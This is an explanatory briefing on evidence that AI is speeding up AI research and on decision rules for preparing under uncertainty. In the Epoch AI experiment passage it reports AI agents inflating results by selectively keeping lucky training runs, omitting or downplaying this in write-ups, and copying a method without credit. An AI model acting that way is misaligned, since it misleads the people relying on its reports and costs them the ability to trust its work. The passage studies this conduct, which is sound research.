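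METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It based this estimate on AECI, Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index, which includes unreleased Anthropic models. From all its evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

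When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was only 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR guessed that AI supplied four-fifths of the extra speed. If so, AI alone sped up progress by a factor of 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7, which matches the factor Lifland and colleagues used to revise their dates. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training didn't cause the acceleration, but thought that things other than AI had probably contributed when it began in late 2025. The staff METR interviewed did not think AI could yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, but they described "signs of life".

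METR could say publicly that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on it, but Anthropic decided what to redact. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, among other things. Even people who saw the redacted material could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divides computing power between safety and making its models more capable.

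Outsiders can check part of the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump, at Mythos, with no lasting change in pace. He argues that the newer internal models rule that out, and notes that they raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. The office can't examine those models, so it must rely partly on METR's judgment, which is stronger evidence than a company's own claim but weaker than an analysis other researchers could repeat.

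The public data also fit another explanation, that Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning models as OpenAI, but a year later. Developers train these models by trial and error to work through a problem before answering. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress on ECI roughly doubled in speed in the middle or later part of 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. AI agents were too weak at the time to explain that change. Anthropic's progress sped up by about the same factor, but not until late 2025. If the cause was the same, Anthropic's models would keep improving at the new pace, without the further acceleration that research feedback would bring. METR's finding that other causes contributed in late 2025 makes this more plausible, but METR had also seen unpublished evidence for attributing most of the current acceleration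 to AI.

### Cotra's extrapolation

A day after METR published its assessment, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much AI must be helping each researcher for overall progress to double. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. The calculation has three steps:

1. Progress comes from better software and from more computing power for training. Computing power didn't speed up, so software has to account for the whole change. If software had supplied half of the earlier progress, it would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra puts the factor at about 2.5 to 3, then widens it to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.
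2. Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as their own time. If the two matter equally, research speeds up by only the square root of the gain in labour. Making software improve two to three times as fast therefore takes a labour gain of four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the gain has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra estimates, it may need to be about ten.

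Making each researcher ten times faster would help much more than hiring ten people for every researcher, because large teams spend time coordinating and some tasks have to be done in sequence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this kind of speedup serial labour acceleration. At a factor of four, a company would find its AI as useful as having no AI but staff who could do everything, including meetings, four times as fast.

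Cotra then supposes the gain keeps growing as models improve. Better AI would make researchers even faster, so they would produce the next improvement sooner. A naive extrapolation of this loop leads to superintelligence within a year.

The extrapolation starts from a very uncertain estimate of the labour gain, because the second step squares the result of the first and so magnifies any error in it. If software supplied half of earlier progress, METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 implies that software is now improving 1.6 to 5 times as fast as before. Squaring those figures gives a labour gain of 2.6 to 25 times, even before the adjustment for ideas getting harder to find. Crediting some of the acceleration to causes other than AI would lower the whole range.

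Anthropic's staff report a productivity gain of about 12 times, which agrees with Cotra's estimate. But Tadepalli notes that they gave this figure by adding emoji reactions to informal Slack polls. He suspects that asking for a multiple encourages high answers, since people who choose "12 times" might hesitate to say they were 1,100% more productive. In a May review of an earlier survey at the company, METR (2026) had objected to the sample size, the wording and the coarse answer choices. The self-reports therefore add little support to Cotra's estimate, which is already uncertain.

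Tadepalli has two further objections to forecasts of superintelligence in 2027. The first is that Google DeepMind's public models have caught up with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which is surprising if better internal AI gives a company a decisive advantage. But DeepMind may still be behind on its internal models. The second is that METR's findings concern only AI research. An AI that could replace AI researchers might still need data from hospitals, factories or courts before it could outperform experts there. The second objection seems stronger, since the published assessment doesn't address that step. It is less reassuring about the office's own event, which only requires AI to replace the researchers.

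Mowshowitz finds the acceleration unsurprising and thinks people who were shocked by it should ask why. Greenblatt, for instance, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Even readers who reject Cotra's one-year extrapolation have to explain why a careful forecaster's range was too low.

### An AI asked to invent a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an October experiment in which Epoch AI tested the ability that full automation would need. AI agents had to come up with a new way of training a model, write the code, run experiments and analyse the results, all without internet access. Each agent had 3,000 hours of computing time on a graphics chip, at a cost of thousands of dollars.

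The researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Human researchers published SDPO too late for the first two AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to have learned about it in training. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the starting method, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared results after similar amounts of training time and excluded gains outside the rules, Sol achieved 15%, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

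Both models exaggerated their success by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the ones that happened to score well, although they acknowledged in their working notes that this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model, and barely mentioned them in its write-up. Sol left its repeats out. A company that used such agents would need people to check their work, which would use up some of the time saved.

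Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training still fell short of its published result, so knowing about a good idea evidently wasn't enough to carry it out. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding SDPO without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after several disappointing experiments.

This is good evidence that AI available to the public in mid-2026 couldn't replace Anthropic's researchers, but weaker evidence about how long that will last. The experiment used one invention, which researchers chose because it had worked. Most human ideas for training methods fail, so a typical researcher with the same budget might also have fallen short. Owen and Bye stress that the newest models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

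The result is also compatible with METR's, because Epoch AI tested agents working alone, while METR studied people working with AI. An assistant that writes code quickly can make a good researcher much faster even if it can't tell a promising idea from a poor one, but the office's event requires AI that can do both.

### Whether bottlenecks will last

A bottleneck is the part of a process that limits how fast the whole process can go. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, two of which the researchers spend waiting for training runs. AI that did all the other work instantly would make the project five times as fast. A more intelligent AI could speed it up further only by shortening the runs.

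In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the research feedback loop into three stages and asks what METR's findings imply about each. More capable AI provides more research labour, more labour produces more effective research, and more research produces more capable AI. He thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had believed, because about two years' worth of gains on the index brought a surprisingly large increase in labour.

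Davidson changed his mind much less about the second stage, where a lack of computing power could hold up experiments. Progress at Anthropic roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, so extra labour clearly helps. But a lack of computing power could still limit progress once it reaches several times today's pace. Some new methods may also work only in very large models, so researchers couldn't discover them without larger training runs. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and outsiders can't read its analysis of possible bottlenecks. Davidson concludes that accelerating progress has become more likely but that it "could still go either way".

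Some recent progress may also have come from rapid increases in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), which can't continue at the same pace for long. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted that growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. A company that spends 1% of its budget on reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold and spend only 9% more overall, but if the share is half, the same increase multiplies the whole budget by 5.5. METR's findings show no slowdown yet, at least at Anthropic, but it is reasonable to allow a year before judging a prediction about 2026 or 2027.

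Real work may slow AI down in ways that benchmarks don't measure. One sign is the growing gap that Naam found between test tasks and real work at OpenAI. Researchers at AI companies still have to clarify vague goals, combine work from several teams and decide when a result is good enough. AI might learn to do these things too, but it gets less practice at them because nobody can grade the results automatically.

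People who expect bottlenecks to last argue convincingly against forecasts that simply multiply today's speed-up, but less convincingly that progress will return to its old pace. A company that runs into a bottleneck has a strong incentive to put its fastest researchers and its AI to work on removing it, and better software already reduces the computing power that each experiment needs. The pace of progress will depend on whether companies can remove bottlenecks as quickly as new ones appear. Past data can't settle that, because AI has never done this much of the research before.

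### What the office can bound

For 2027, the office can bound computing power best, because next year's chips will come mostly from factories that already exist. It plans for AI computing capacity to grow two- to threefold. For AI's abilities, it plans for one to four years' worth of progress at the pace of 2024 and most of 2025. (Both ranges are invented.) It sets the low end by assuming the recent acceleration was temporary, and the high end by taking METR's upper figure of 3 and adding some further acceleration.

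That range assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down and that people still do an essential part of the research throughout the year. If AI replaced them early in 2027, the upper end could be far too low. Software efficiency used to triple each year, and if it now improves three times as fast, it doubles about every two and a half months. If r is 2 and AI does all the research, the remaining doublings would together take less than nine months. METR's finding that AI can't yet make major contributions alone suggests that AI is unlikely to replace human researchers right away, but it doesn't rule this out for the second half of the year.

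For the five years to the end of 2031, the office can bound only the inputs. Computing capacity might grow 100-fold if the present trend continues, or tenfold if power or money runs short. Revenue can't keep growing eightfold a year. None of this gives a useful upper bound on what AI will be able to do, because r could be above or below 1. The feedback model gives an 11-fold gain in software efficiency in one case and a gain that stops only at an unknown limit in the other.

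The office cannot bound how capable AI will eventually become, or how much damage it could then do. Physics limits how many calculations a chip can make with a given amount of energy, but nobody knows what a much better program could achieve with the same calculations. In its planning table, the office gives a range for AI's abilities at the end of 2027. For 2031, it lists today's abilities as the lower bound and leaves the upper bound blank.

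## Choosing how much to prepare when odds and damage are uncertain

The office can't put an upper limit on AI's abilities in 2031, but it has to set its budget now. It can wait, prepare moderately or prepare fully. Progress counts as "fast" if the AI arrives by the end of 2028 and as "slow" if it doesn't. The table shows the office's loss in each case, which is the cost of preparing plus the damage that remains. All the figures are invented. One unit is $5 million, so full preparation would use the whole $100 million budget.

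| Option | Cost | Share of damage that remains | Loss if progress is slow | Loss if progress is fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100 |
| Moderate preparation | 5 | 25% | 5 | 30 |
| Full preparation | 20 | 5% | 20 | 25 |

If progress is fast, the first 5 units of spending prevent 75 units of damage. The next 15 units prevent only another 20.

### Expected loss

An option's expected loss is the average of its possible losses, weighted by their probabilities. If p is the probability of fast progress, the expected losses are:

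- wait: 100p
- moderate preparation: 5 + 25p
- full preparation: 20 + 5p

Waiting and moderate preparation are equally good when 100p = 5 + 25p, or p = 6.7%. Moderate and full preparation are equally good when 5 + 25p = 20 + 5p, or p = 75%. So waiting is best when p is below 6.7%, moderate preparation is best between 6.7% and 75%, and full preparation is best above 75%.

Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, give a general formula for such thresholds. Their example is a doctor who must either monitor a patient or treat the patient aggressively, without knowing whether the patient is ill. In terms of losses, the formula is:

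threshold = extra loss if the precaution is unnecessary / (that extra loss + saving if it is necessary)

Full preparation loses 15 more than moderate preparation if progress is slow and 5 less if it is fast. It therefore has the lower expected loss only if the probability of fast progress is above 15 / (15 + 5), or 75%.

| Chance of fast progress | Wait | Moderate | Full | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
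| 5% | 5 | 6.3 | 20.3 | Wait |
| 10% | 10 | 7.5 | 20.5 | Moderate |
| 33% | 33 | 13.3 | 21.7 | Moderate |
| 60% | 60 | 20 | 23 | Moderate |
| 80% | 80 | 25 | 24 | Full |

Full preparation is the best choice at the adviser's estimate of 80%, but moderate preparation is best at the office's working estimate of 33%, which allows for the adviser's overconfidence, and at the alternative estimates of 52% and 67%. If the finance director says 10% and an enthusiast says 60%, they don't need to agree on the odds, because both should choose moderate preparation.

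The two possible mistakes also differ in size. If the office prepares moderately and 80% was the right probability, its expected loss is 1 unit higher than it could have been. If it prepares fully and 33% was right, its expected loss is 8.4 units higher.

Minimising expected loss makes sense when the probabilities have some basis and the decision-maker can absorb the losses. The method treats a 1% chance of losing 1,000 as no worse than a certain loss of 10. This suits a government making hundreds of similar decisions, since its good and bad luck will roughly cancel out. The method can mislead a decision-maker who could not recover from the larger loss.

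### If the damage is ten times as large

Suppose fast progress would do 1,000 units of damage instead of 100, and preparation still prevents the same share of it. If progress is fast, moderate preparation then loses 255 and full preparation loses 70. The thresholds fall to 0.67% and 7.5%. At a 33% chance of fast progress, the expected losses are 330 for waiting, 87.5 for moderate preparation and 36.5 for full preparation, so full preparation is clearly best. The finance director and the enthusiast should still make the same choice, but that choice is now full preparation.

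The choice depends on the probability multiplied by the damage. Moderate preparation is best when that product is between 6.7 and 75 units, and full preparation is best above 75. At the office's estimated probability of 33%, full preparation is best if the expected damage exceeds about 227 units. The true probability can't be much more than three times that estimate, because it can't exceed 100%, but the damage could be ten or a thousand times the office's estimate. The office has spent far more effort estimating the date than the damage, and should put more effort into estimating the damage.

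The office may not know which damage figure is right. If it gives 1,000 a 10% chance and 100 a 90% chance, the average damage is 190, and moderate preparation remains best. Full preparation becomes best once the chance of the larger figure exceeds about 14%.

Price (2023) applies the same reasoning to AI in *Big Bang, Low Bar*. He argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be for us to safely ignore it. In the office's table, when the damage is 100, waiting is best only if the chance of it is below 6.7%. If the damage were a million, the chance would have to be below about 7 in a million.

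These results assume that preparation prevents the same share of the damage in a larger disaster. Suppose instead that moderate preparation can never prevent more than 75 units of damage and full preparation can never prevent more than 95. If progress is fast and the damage is 1,000, the loss is then 930 with moderate preparation and 925 with full preparation. The gap is still 5, and the thresholds go back to 6.7% and 75%. A larger disaster justifies more preparation only if the preparation can reduce the additional damage.

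### Minimising the worst loss or the greatest regret

An office that doesn't trust any probability can use the minimax rule, which is to choose the option whose worst loss is smallest. Economists who count gains instead of losses call it maximin. The worst losses are 100 for waiting, 30 for moderate preparation and 25 for full preparation, so an office following the rule would choose full preparation.

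In the minimax regret rule, an option's regret is its loss minus the smallest loss possible in the same future. Waiting has the smallest loss if progress is slow (0), and full preparation has the smallest loss if progress is fast (25).

| Option | Regret if slow | Regret if fast | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 75 | 75 |
| Moderate preparation | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Full preparation | 20 | 0 | 20 |

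Moderate preparation has the smallest maximum regret. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, notes that people sometimes confuse these two rules, although they lead to the same choice only in special cases. With damage of 1,000, both lead to full preparation, because moderate preparation's maximum regret rises to 185 while full preparation's stays at 20.

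Minimax ranks options only by their worst case. The office would choose full preparation even if the chance of fast progress were one in a million. It would also spend a lot for a slightly better worst case. Suppose a fourth option costs 24 and prevents all the damage. Its worst loss is 24, which is 1 less than that of full preparation, so minimax ranks it higher. Compared with full preparation, the office would lose 4 more units if progress is slow and 1 fewer if it is fast. By expected loss, the fourth option is better only if the chance of fast progress is above 80%. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* describes minimax as tempting when nobody can assign probabilities, and includes AI among the subjects where that may be the case.

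Minimax regret also ignores probabilities, and adding an option that the office will reject can change which of the other options it should choose. Suppose someone suggests buying AI companies' shares. The office would lose 40 if progress is slow, but if progress is fast, the profits would cover most of the damage and leave a loss of 5. The smallest possible loss under fast progress is now 5, so moderate preparation's greatest regret rises to 25. Full preparation's greatest regret is still 20 and the shares' is 40, so the office should now choose full preparation.

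A defender could reply that regret depends on what was possible, so a new possibility ought to matter. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes an option's greatest regret as its greatest distance from the best choice. But the office should then check that it could really choose every option on its list. Otherwise, someone could change the decision by adding an unrealistic one.

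Minimax regret can also lead to a mixture of options. Manski discusses a health planner who doesn't know which of two treatments is better and can give each to some of the patients. Suppose the office had no moderate option but could fund any fraction of full preparation and get the same fraction of its benefit. It would fund 75 / (75 + 20), or 79%, and its greatest regret would be about 16 in either future. Moderate preparation does better than this mixture because its first few units of spending prevent so much damage.

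### Using a range of probabilities

The office might use a range of probabilities, a middle option between using one probability and using none. For the chance of fast progress, the range could run from 20%, the office's estimate before hearing from the adviser, to the adviser's 80%. Philosophers call this an imprecise probability. Helgeson lists several theories that represent a person's beliefs with a set of probabilities instead of one, sometimes with a weight for each.

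If the office is willing to weight the probabilities, the range makes no difference to its expected losses. For example, giving 20%, 33% and 80% equal weight has the same effect as using their average of 44%. The range matters only if the office doesn't think it can justify any weights.

Moderate preparation has a lower expected loss than waiting at every probability from 20% to 80%, so waiting can still be ruled out. Applying either minimax or minimax regret to the expected losses is a way to choose between the other two options.

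| Option | Highest expected loss, from 20% to 80% | Greatest regret, from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate preparation | 25 | 1 |
| Full preparation | 24 | 11 |

Under minimax, full preparation is better by one unit, while under minimax regret, moderate preparation is better by ten. Dominitz and Manski show that when only two options remain, minimax regret can be applied simply by comparing the middle of the range with the threshold. Here the middle is 50%, below the 75% threshold, so moderate preparation is better. If the range were 60% to 95%, the middle would be 77.5%, and full preparation would be better.

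It is more honest to give a range of probabilities than a single number that nobody believes, but these rules depend on the ends of the range, which are often its least reliable part. People who want full preparation can argue for raising the upper end, and people who want to save money can argue for lowering the bottom end. If both succeed, the range becomes 0 to 100%, and the office is again ignoring probabilities. The office should therefore decide what evidence would justify an end point before it calculates the result.

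### Damage with no known limit

So far the office has assumed the damage is either 100 or 1,000 units. Suppose it also considers larger disasters, each ten times as damaging and a tenth as likely as the one before: a 1% chance of 1,000 units, a 0.1% chance of 10,000, and so on. Each adds 10 units to the expected damage, so the total grows without limit as more disasters are included. If each disaster were a hundredth as likely as the one before, they would add 10, 1, 0.1 and so on, and the total would never exceed about 11.

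The office started with an expected damage of 33, from a 33% chance of losing 100. Adding five larger disasters raises the total to 83, which is above 75 and so favours full preparation. The fifth is a one-in-a-million chance of $50 trillion in damage, so the decision to spend another $75 million would depend on a probability that nobody can estimate.

A distribution has a fat tail if extreme outcomes become less likely only slowly as they get more extreme. The economist Martin Weitzman argued that fat tails are hard to avoid when people have limited experience of disasters. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, proved what he called the "dismal theorem". In outline:

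1. Let C be future consumption as a fraction of today's. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to poorer people, in proportion to C^(−η). Weitzman suggests that η is about 2, so if consumption fell to a tenth of today's, an extra unit would be worth 100 times as much.
2. Let Y be the natural logarithm of C. The amount that people should give up today for one guaranteed unit in the future is the average of e^(−ηY), multiplied by a discount for the delay.
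3. If Y follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a known spread, this average is finite, because the probability of extreme losses falls faster than e^(−ηY) rises.
4. In practice, nobody knows the spread and researchers have to estimate it from limited data. Averaging over all the spreads that it might have produces a different curve, Student's t-distribution. It looks much like the normal distribution in the middle, but its tails are fat. The probability of an extreme loss falls only as a power of its size, |Y|^(−m), where m increases with the amount of data.
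5. For very large losses, e^(−ηY) rises exponentially, and an exponential eventually outgrows any power. The average is therefore infinite, however much data researchers have.

Taken literally, Weitzman's theorem implies that people should give up almost everything they have today to protect the future. He didn't recommend that, and instead set a minimum level of consumption based on how much people would pay to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that ends civilisation. If they value survival at 100 times a year's consumption, the minimum is about 1% of today's consumption; at 1,000 times, it is about 0.1%. Under the theorem, the average grows without limit as the value people place on survival increases.

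With a minimum level of consumption, the average is finite, but it depends heavily on where the minimum is set. If η is 2, an extra unit of consumption is worth 10,000 times as much as it is today when consumption is at 1% of today's level, and a million times as much at 0.1%. Weitzman argues that analysts can easily remove the infinity by cutting off the tail, but the answer then depends on where they cut it.

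The economist William Nordhaus replied in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) that the theorem depends on special assumptions. He considers a simpler case in which the probability of consumption near C is proportional to C^t as C approaches zero. The average value of an extra unit of consumption is then finite as long as η is less than t + 1. A fat tail therefore makes the average infinite only if people are also averse enough to risk.

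To estimate how fat the tail is in practice, Nordhaus looked at changes in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output per person fell by at least 15% in 11% of the periods. Most of his estimates of t were between about 2.3 and 4.5. If t is 3, η would have to be at least 4 for the average to be infinite, which he considers more risk-averse than people normally are.

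These data are reassuring about wars and recessions but less so about AI. A country whose economy collapses can trade with others and receive aid, which wouldn't be possible if the disaster affected the whole world. Records of past recessions also can't include the end of civilisation. Weitzman also assumed a fat tail for the logarithm of consumption, which makes near-total losses much more likely than in Nordhaus's simpler case.

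Nordhaus's objection about policy is more useful to the office. The theorem is about how bad the future might be, but it doesn't include any action that could change it. If an asteroid might destroy the Earth and nobody could stop it, the danger would be irrelevant to how much to spend on stopping it. Similarly, the office should leave the $50 trillion disaster out of its choice if full preparation would do no more to prevent it than moderate preparation would.

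Nordhaus suggests testing how much extreme outcomes matter by including more and more extreme cases. If engineers plan for the worst earthquake in 100 years, they might ban building within 100 metres of a fault. They can repeat the calculation for the worst earthquake in 1,000 years, 10,000 years and so on. If the distance levels off, they have a usable answer. If it keeps growing, from 200 metres to 400 and then 1,000, there is no best distance. Nordhaus concluded that nobody had yet found a case as extreme as the theorem describes, but he thought analysts should keep looking and mentioned "robotic enslavement" as one possibility.

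Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics. One of those ideas still holds despite Nordhaus's criticism. When nobody knows how bad the damage could be, leaving out the extreme cases is an assumption about them. The office should therefore report how its choice changes as it includes larger disasters, instead of excluding those above a convenient size.

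### Pascal's mugging

If a large enough disaster can outweigh any small probability, an office that minimises expected loss is easy to exploit. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines an unarmed mugger who asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet, claiming to have magical powers and promising a huge reward tomorrow. Pascal gives this a chance of one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal values the wallet at one happy day and the expected reward is 100 happy days, so he hands over the wallet.

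Earlier in the dialogue, Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger will pay him 100 livres, and a much smaller chance that he will pay 20,000. A bigger promise may seem less likely to be true, but Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), which named the problem, points out that a promise can grow much faster than its probability falls. Some formal theories make a claim less probable the longer its shortest description is, but mathematicians have short ways of writing enormous numbers. A few symbols are enough to write a tower of 3s, each the exponent of the one below, more than 7 trillion levels high.

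One reply is to limit how much any outcome can count. Suppose society counts the end of civilisation as a loss of $10 quadrillion, about 100 times the world's annual output. A 10⁻²⁰ chance of it would then justify spending only a hundredth of a cent. Without a limit, Nordhaus notes, Weitzman's utility function implies that we should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, however small the chance of a hit. But a limit also means that beyond some point, further deaths hardly count, which many people find unacceptable.

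*Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* proposes disregarding very small probabilities but describes any cut-off as somewhat arbitrary. A cut-off can also fail when small risks add up. Suppose an office ignores any risk below one in a million, and 10,000 laboratories each have a one in two million chance of causing a disaster. The office would ignore the risk from each laboratory, although the combined risk is about 0.5%.

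The economist Robin Hanson suggested a "leverage penalty", which assigns a lower probability to claims that one person is in a position to affect a huge number of others. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objected that this could lead people to dismiss such claims even when the evidence makes them probable enough to take seriously. Someone could also reply that paying the mugger might be as likely to cause vast harm as vast benefit, so the two possibilities would cancel out unless some evidence favored one.

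None of these replies has settled the problem, but it has little bearing on the office's decision because neither a 33% chance nor a 1% chance is tiny. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* criticizes how people now use "Pascal's mugging" for any argument about unlikely events with high stakes, which would include the argument for buying fire insurance.

American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) uses this valuation to calculate that if AI poses such a risk over the next two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year to reduce it could be justified. In most of the scenarios he considers, spending at least 1% a year is worthwhile, even if future generations are given no weight. Jones estimates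 that during the Covid-19 pandemic the United States in effect spent about 4% of GDP on a risk of death of roughly 0.3%.

Shulman and Thornley also argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes. They contrast this with an argument based on the value of the far future, which would justify reducing the risk of extinction even if it required extreme sacrifices from people alive today. They think democratic governments can't use that argument. Both arguments still require measures that work. Jones's 5% depends on how much the spending reduces the risk, and money spent on useless measures would be wasted even if the risk were 50%.

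### Precautions carry risks too

The precautionary principle is the idea that people should guard against serious harm without waiting for proof that it will happen. Its strong form puts the burden of proof on whoever creates the possible risk and requires regulation even when nobody can show that significant harm is likely.

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the strong form of the principle gives no guidance. Regulating and doing nothing both create risks, so the principle forbids both. One of his examples, in the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, is arsenic in American drinking water. In the worst case, the existing limit might have allowed more than 100 deaths a year. But a stricter limit could make public water more expensive, and families who dug their own wells to save money might end up drinking more arsenic.

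Full preparation for AI could also do harm. For example, emergency powers meant for dangerous AI might delay a useful medical system. A 10% chance of such a side effect, with a loss of 60 units, would add 6 to full preparation's expected loss, making it 26 if progress is slow and 31 if it is fast. Moderate preparation, at 5 and 30, would then be better whatever the probability of fast progress. It would also be the minimax choice, because full preparation's worst loss would be 85. If the damage were 1,000, however, full preparation would still have the lower expected loss at any probability of fast progress above 10.5%.

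Sunstein rejects some kinds of precaution, but in *Laws of Fear* he finds minimax appealing when the worst outcome is extremely bad and science can't assign it a probability. He discusses global warming as an example. *Deep uncertainty and incommensurability* connects rules like minimax with the maxim "Live to fight another day". That maxim is the best argument for these rules, because people who survive an excessive precaution can correct the mistake, which is impossible after extinction.

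A precaution might also help in futures that nobody has thought of. Dominitz and Manski add a "none of the above" future to the decision table to cover these. They give it a weight, as they do the other futures, but unlike probabilities, the weights don't have to add up to 100%. They then set limits on how much better one option could do than another in that future, without trying to describe what would happen in it.

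At 33%, moderate preparation beats full preparation by 8.4 units in the futures the office has listed. If the unlisted future has a weight of 0.05, full preparation is better overall if its advantage there is at least 168 units (8.4 / 0.05). If its advantage is certainly less than 168, moderate preparation is better. If the advantage could be anywhere from 50 to 400, the calculation doesn't show which is better.

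To derive the precautionary principle, Dominitz and Manski assume that the safe option does at least as well as the alternative in the unlisted future, and possibly much better. A supporter of precaution has to make the same assumption, but Sunstein objects that we often don't know which option is safe. Training inspectors is unlikely to make an unforeseen disaster much worse, but giving one agency control of the country's most powerful AI might.

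### Which rule to use, and who should choose it

| Situation | Reasonable rule |
|---|---|
| The office has rough estimates of probability and damage, and can absorb the loss | Minimise expected loss |
| It has only a range of probabilities, but can limit the damage and list its real options | Minimise the greatest regret across the range |
| The worst case would be irreversible, and a precaution is affordable and unlikely to do serious harm | Minimise the worst loss |
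| It can't put a limit on the damage | Compare expected losses at several stated limits, counting only damage that preparation can reduce |

The choice of rule is partly a value judgment. Manski points out that when no option is best in every future, a rule can make a choice reasonable, but nobody can show that the choice is optimal. He proposes that society decide what counts as a good outcome and researchers work out which futures are possible. For the office, that means ministers should decide how to compare lives with money, how much future generations count and how much extra to pay to avoid a disaster. The adviser can tell them what follows from each answer but has no special authority to pick the answer.

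These judgments can change the result. Suppose ministers weight each loss by its square, so that a loss of 30 counts as nine times as bad as a loss of 10. The threshold for choosing full over moderate preparation then falls from 75% to 58%. Moderate preparation would still be the better choice at the office's working estimate of 33%, but full preparation would now be better at its alternative estimate of 67%.

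The ministers decide to count losses in the ordinary way, and the office assigns a 10% chance to the larger damage figure of 1,000. At the office's working estimate of 33%, the expected loss is 20.7 for moderate preparation and 23.1 for full preparation. The office therefore chooses moderate preparation by a small margin and tells the ministers that the damage estimate is the weakest part of the calculation.

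## Which preparations to make now

The office has chosen moderate preparation, which costs 5 units, or $25 million, and now has to decide what to buy. A measure that suits one future may be useless in another. For example, a retraining scheme that takes three years to build would come too late if AI replaced researchers next summer. The office therefore looks for robust actions, which do acceptably well in every future it considers, even if they aren't the best choice in any of them.

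### Robust Decision Making

Researchers at RAND developed Robust Decision Making (RDM) to find such actions. An RDM study has five steps:

1. The people with a stake in the decision list their aims, their options and the things they are unsure about.
2. Analysts use a computer model to run each option through hundreds or thousands of possible futures, without first deciding how likely each one is.
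3. They look for the conditions under which each option fails. Software searches the results for the few factors that best separate the failures from the successes.
4. They compare what each option gives up to avoid failing.
5. They repair the weak options or combine them, then test the new versions in the same way.

As in the study of Boston's reservoirs, analysts first find the conditions for failure and only then consider probabilities, if they use them at all. The parties may agree on whether those conditions are likely enough to worry about even if they disagree about almost everything else. Analysts often favour the option whose regret stays below some limit in the most futures, so the single worst case has less influence than under minimax regret.

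A study of the Colorado River, which supplies water to nearly 40 million people, followed these steps. In 2010 the US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states began to examine whether the river could meet demand until 2060. They combined many projections of the river's flow with six scenarios for demand and two for how the dams would operate, which produced 23,508 possible futures.

One aim was to keep Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, at least 1,000 feet above sea level. The analysts found that existing management was likely to fail if the river's long-term average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and flow also averaged below 13 million during an eight-year drought. (An acre-foot is the amount of water that covers one acre to a depth of one foot.) The historical record already included such conditions, so people could take them seriously without believing a particular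 climate forecast.

The states then assembled four packages of measures, such as desalination, reuse of waste water and conservation on farms. One package focused on reliable supply and another on the environment. A third included all the measures in both, and the fourth only those they shared. The model added the next most cost-effective measure whenever the reservoirs or the recent flow dropped too low. In futures with declining supply, Lake Mead was dangerously low in the fewest years under the reliability package and the all-inclusive one, but these could cost up to $7.5 billion a year. The environmental package cost at most $5.25 billion but protected the lake less well.

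A later analysis compared this step-by-step approach with two fixed plans. Carrying on as before did badly in dry futures, and building everything at once wasted money in wet ones. Adding measures as needed did reasonably well in both, although in many of the driest futures no package was enough. The states went ahead with the measures they were least likely to regret.

The Colorado analysts could use the Bureau's existing, detailed model of the river. The office can't do the same, because nobody has a comparable model of how AI advances or does damage. RDM also can't test an option against a future that nobody thought to include.

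### Trying it on AI measures

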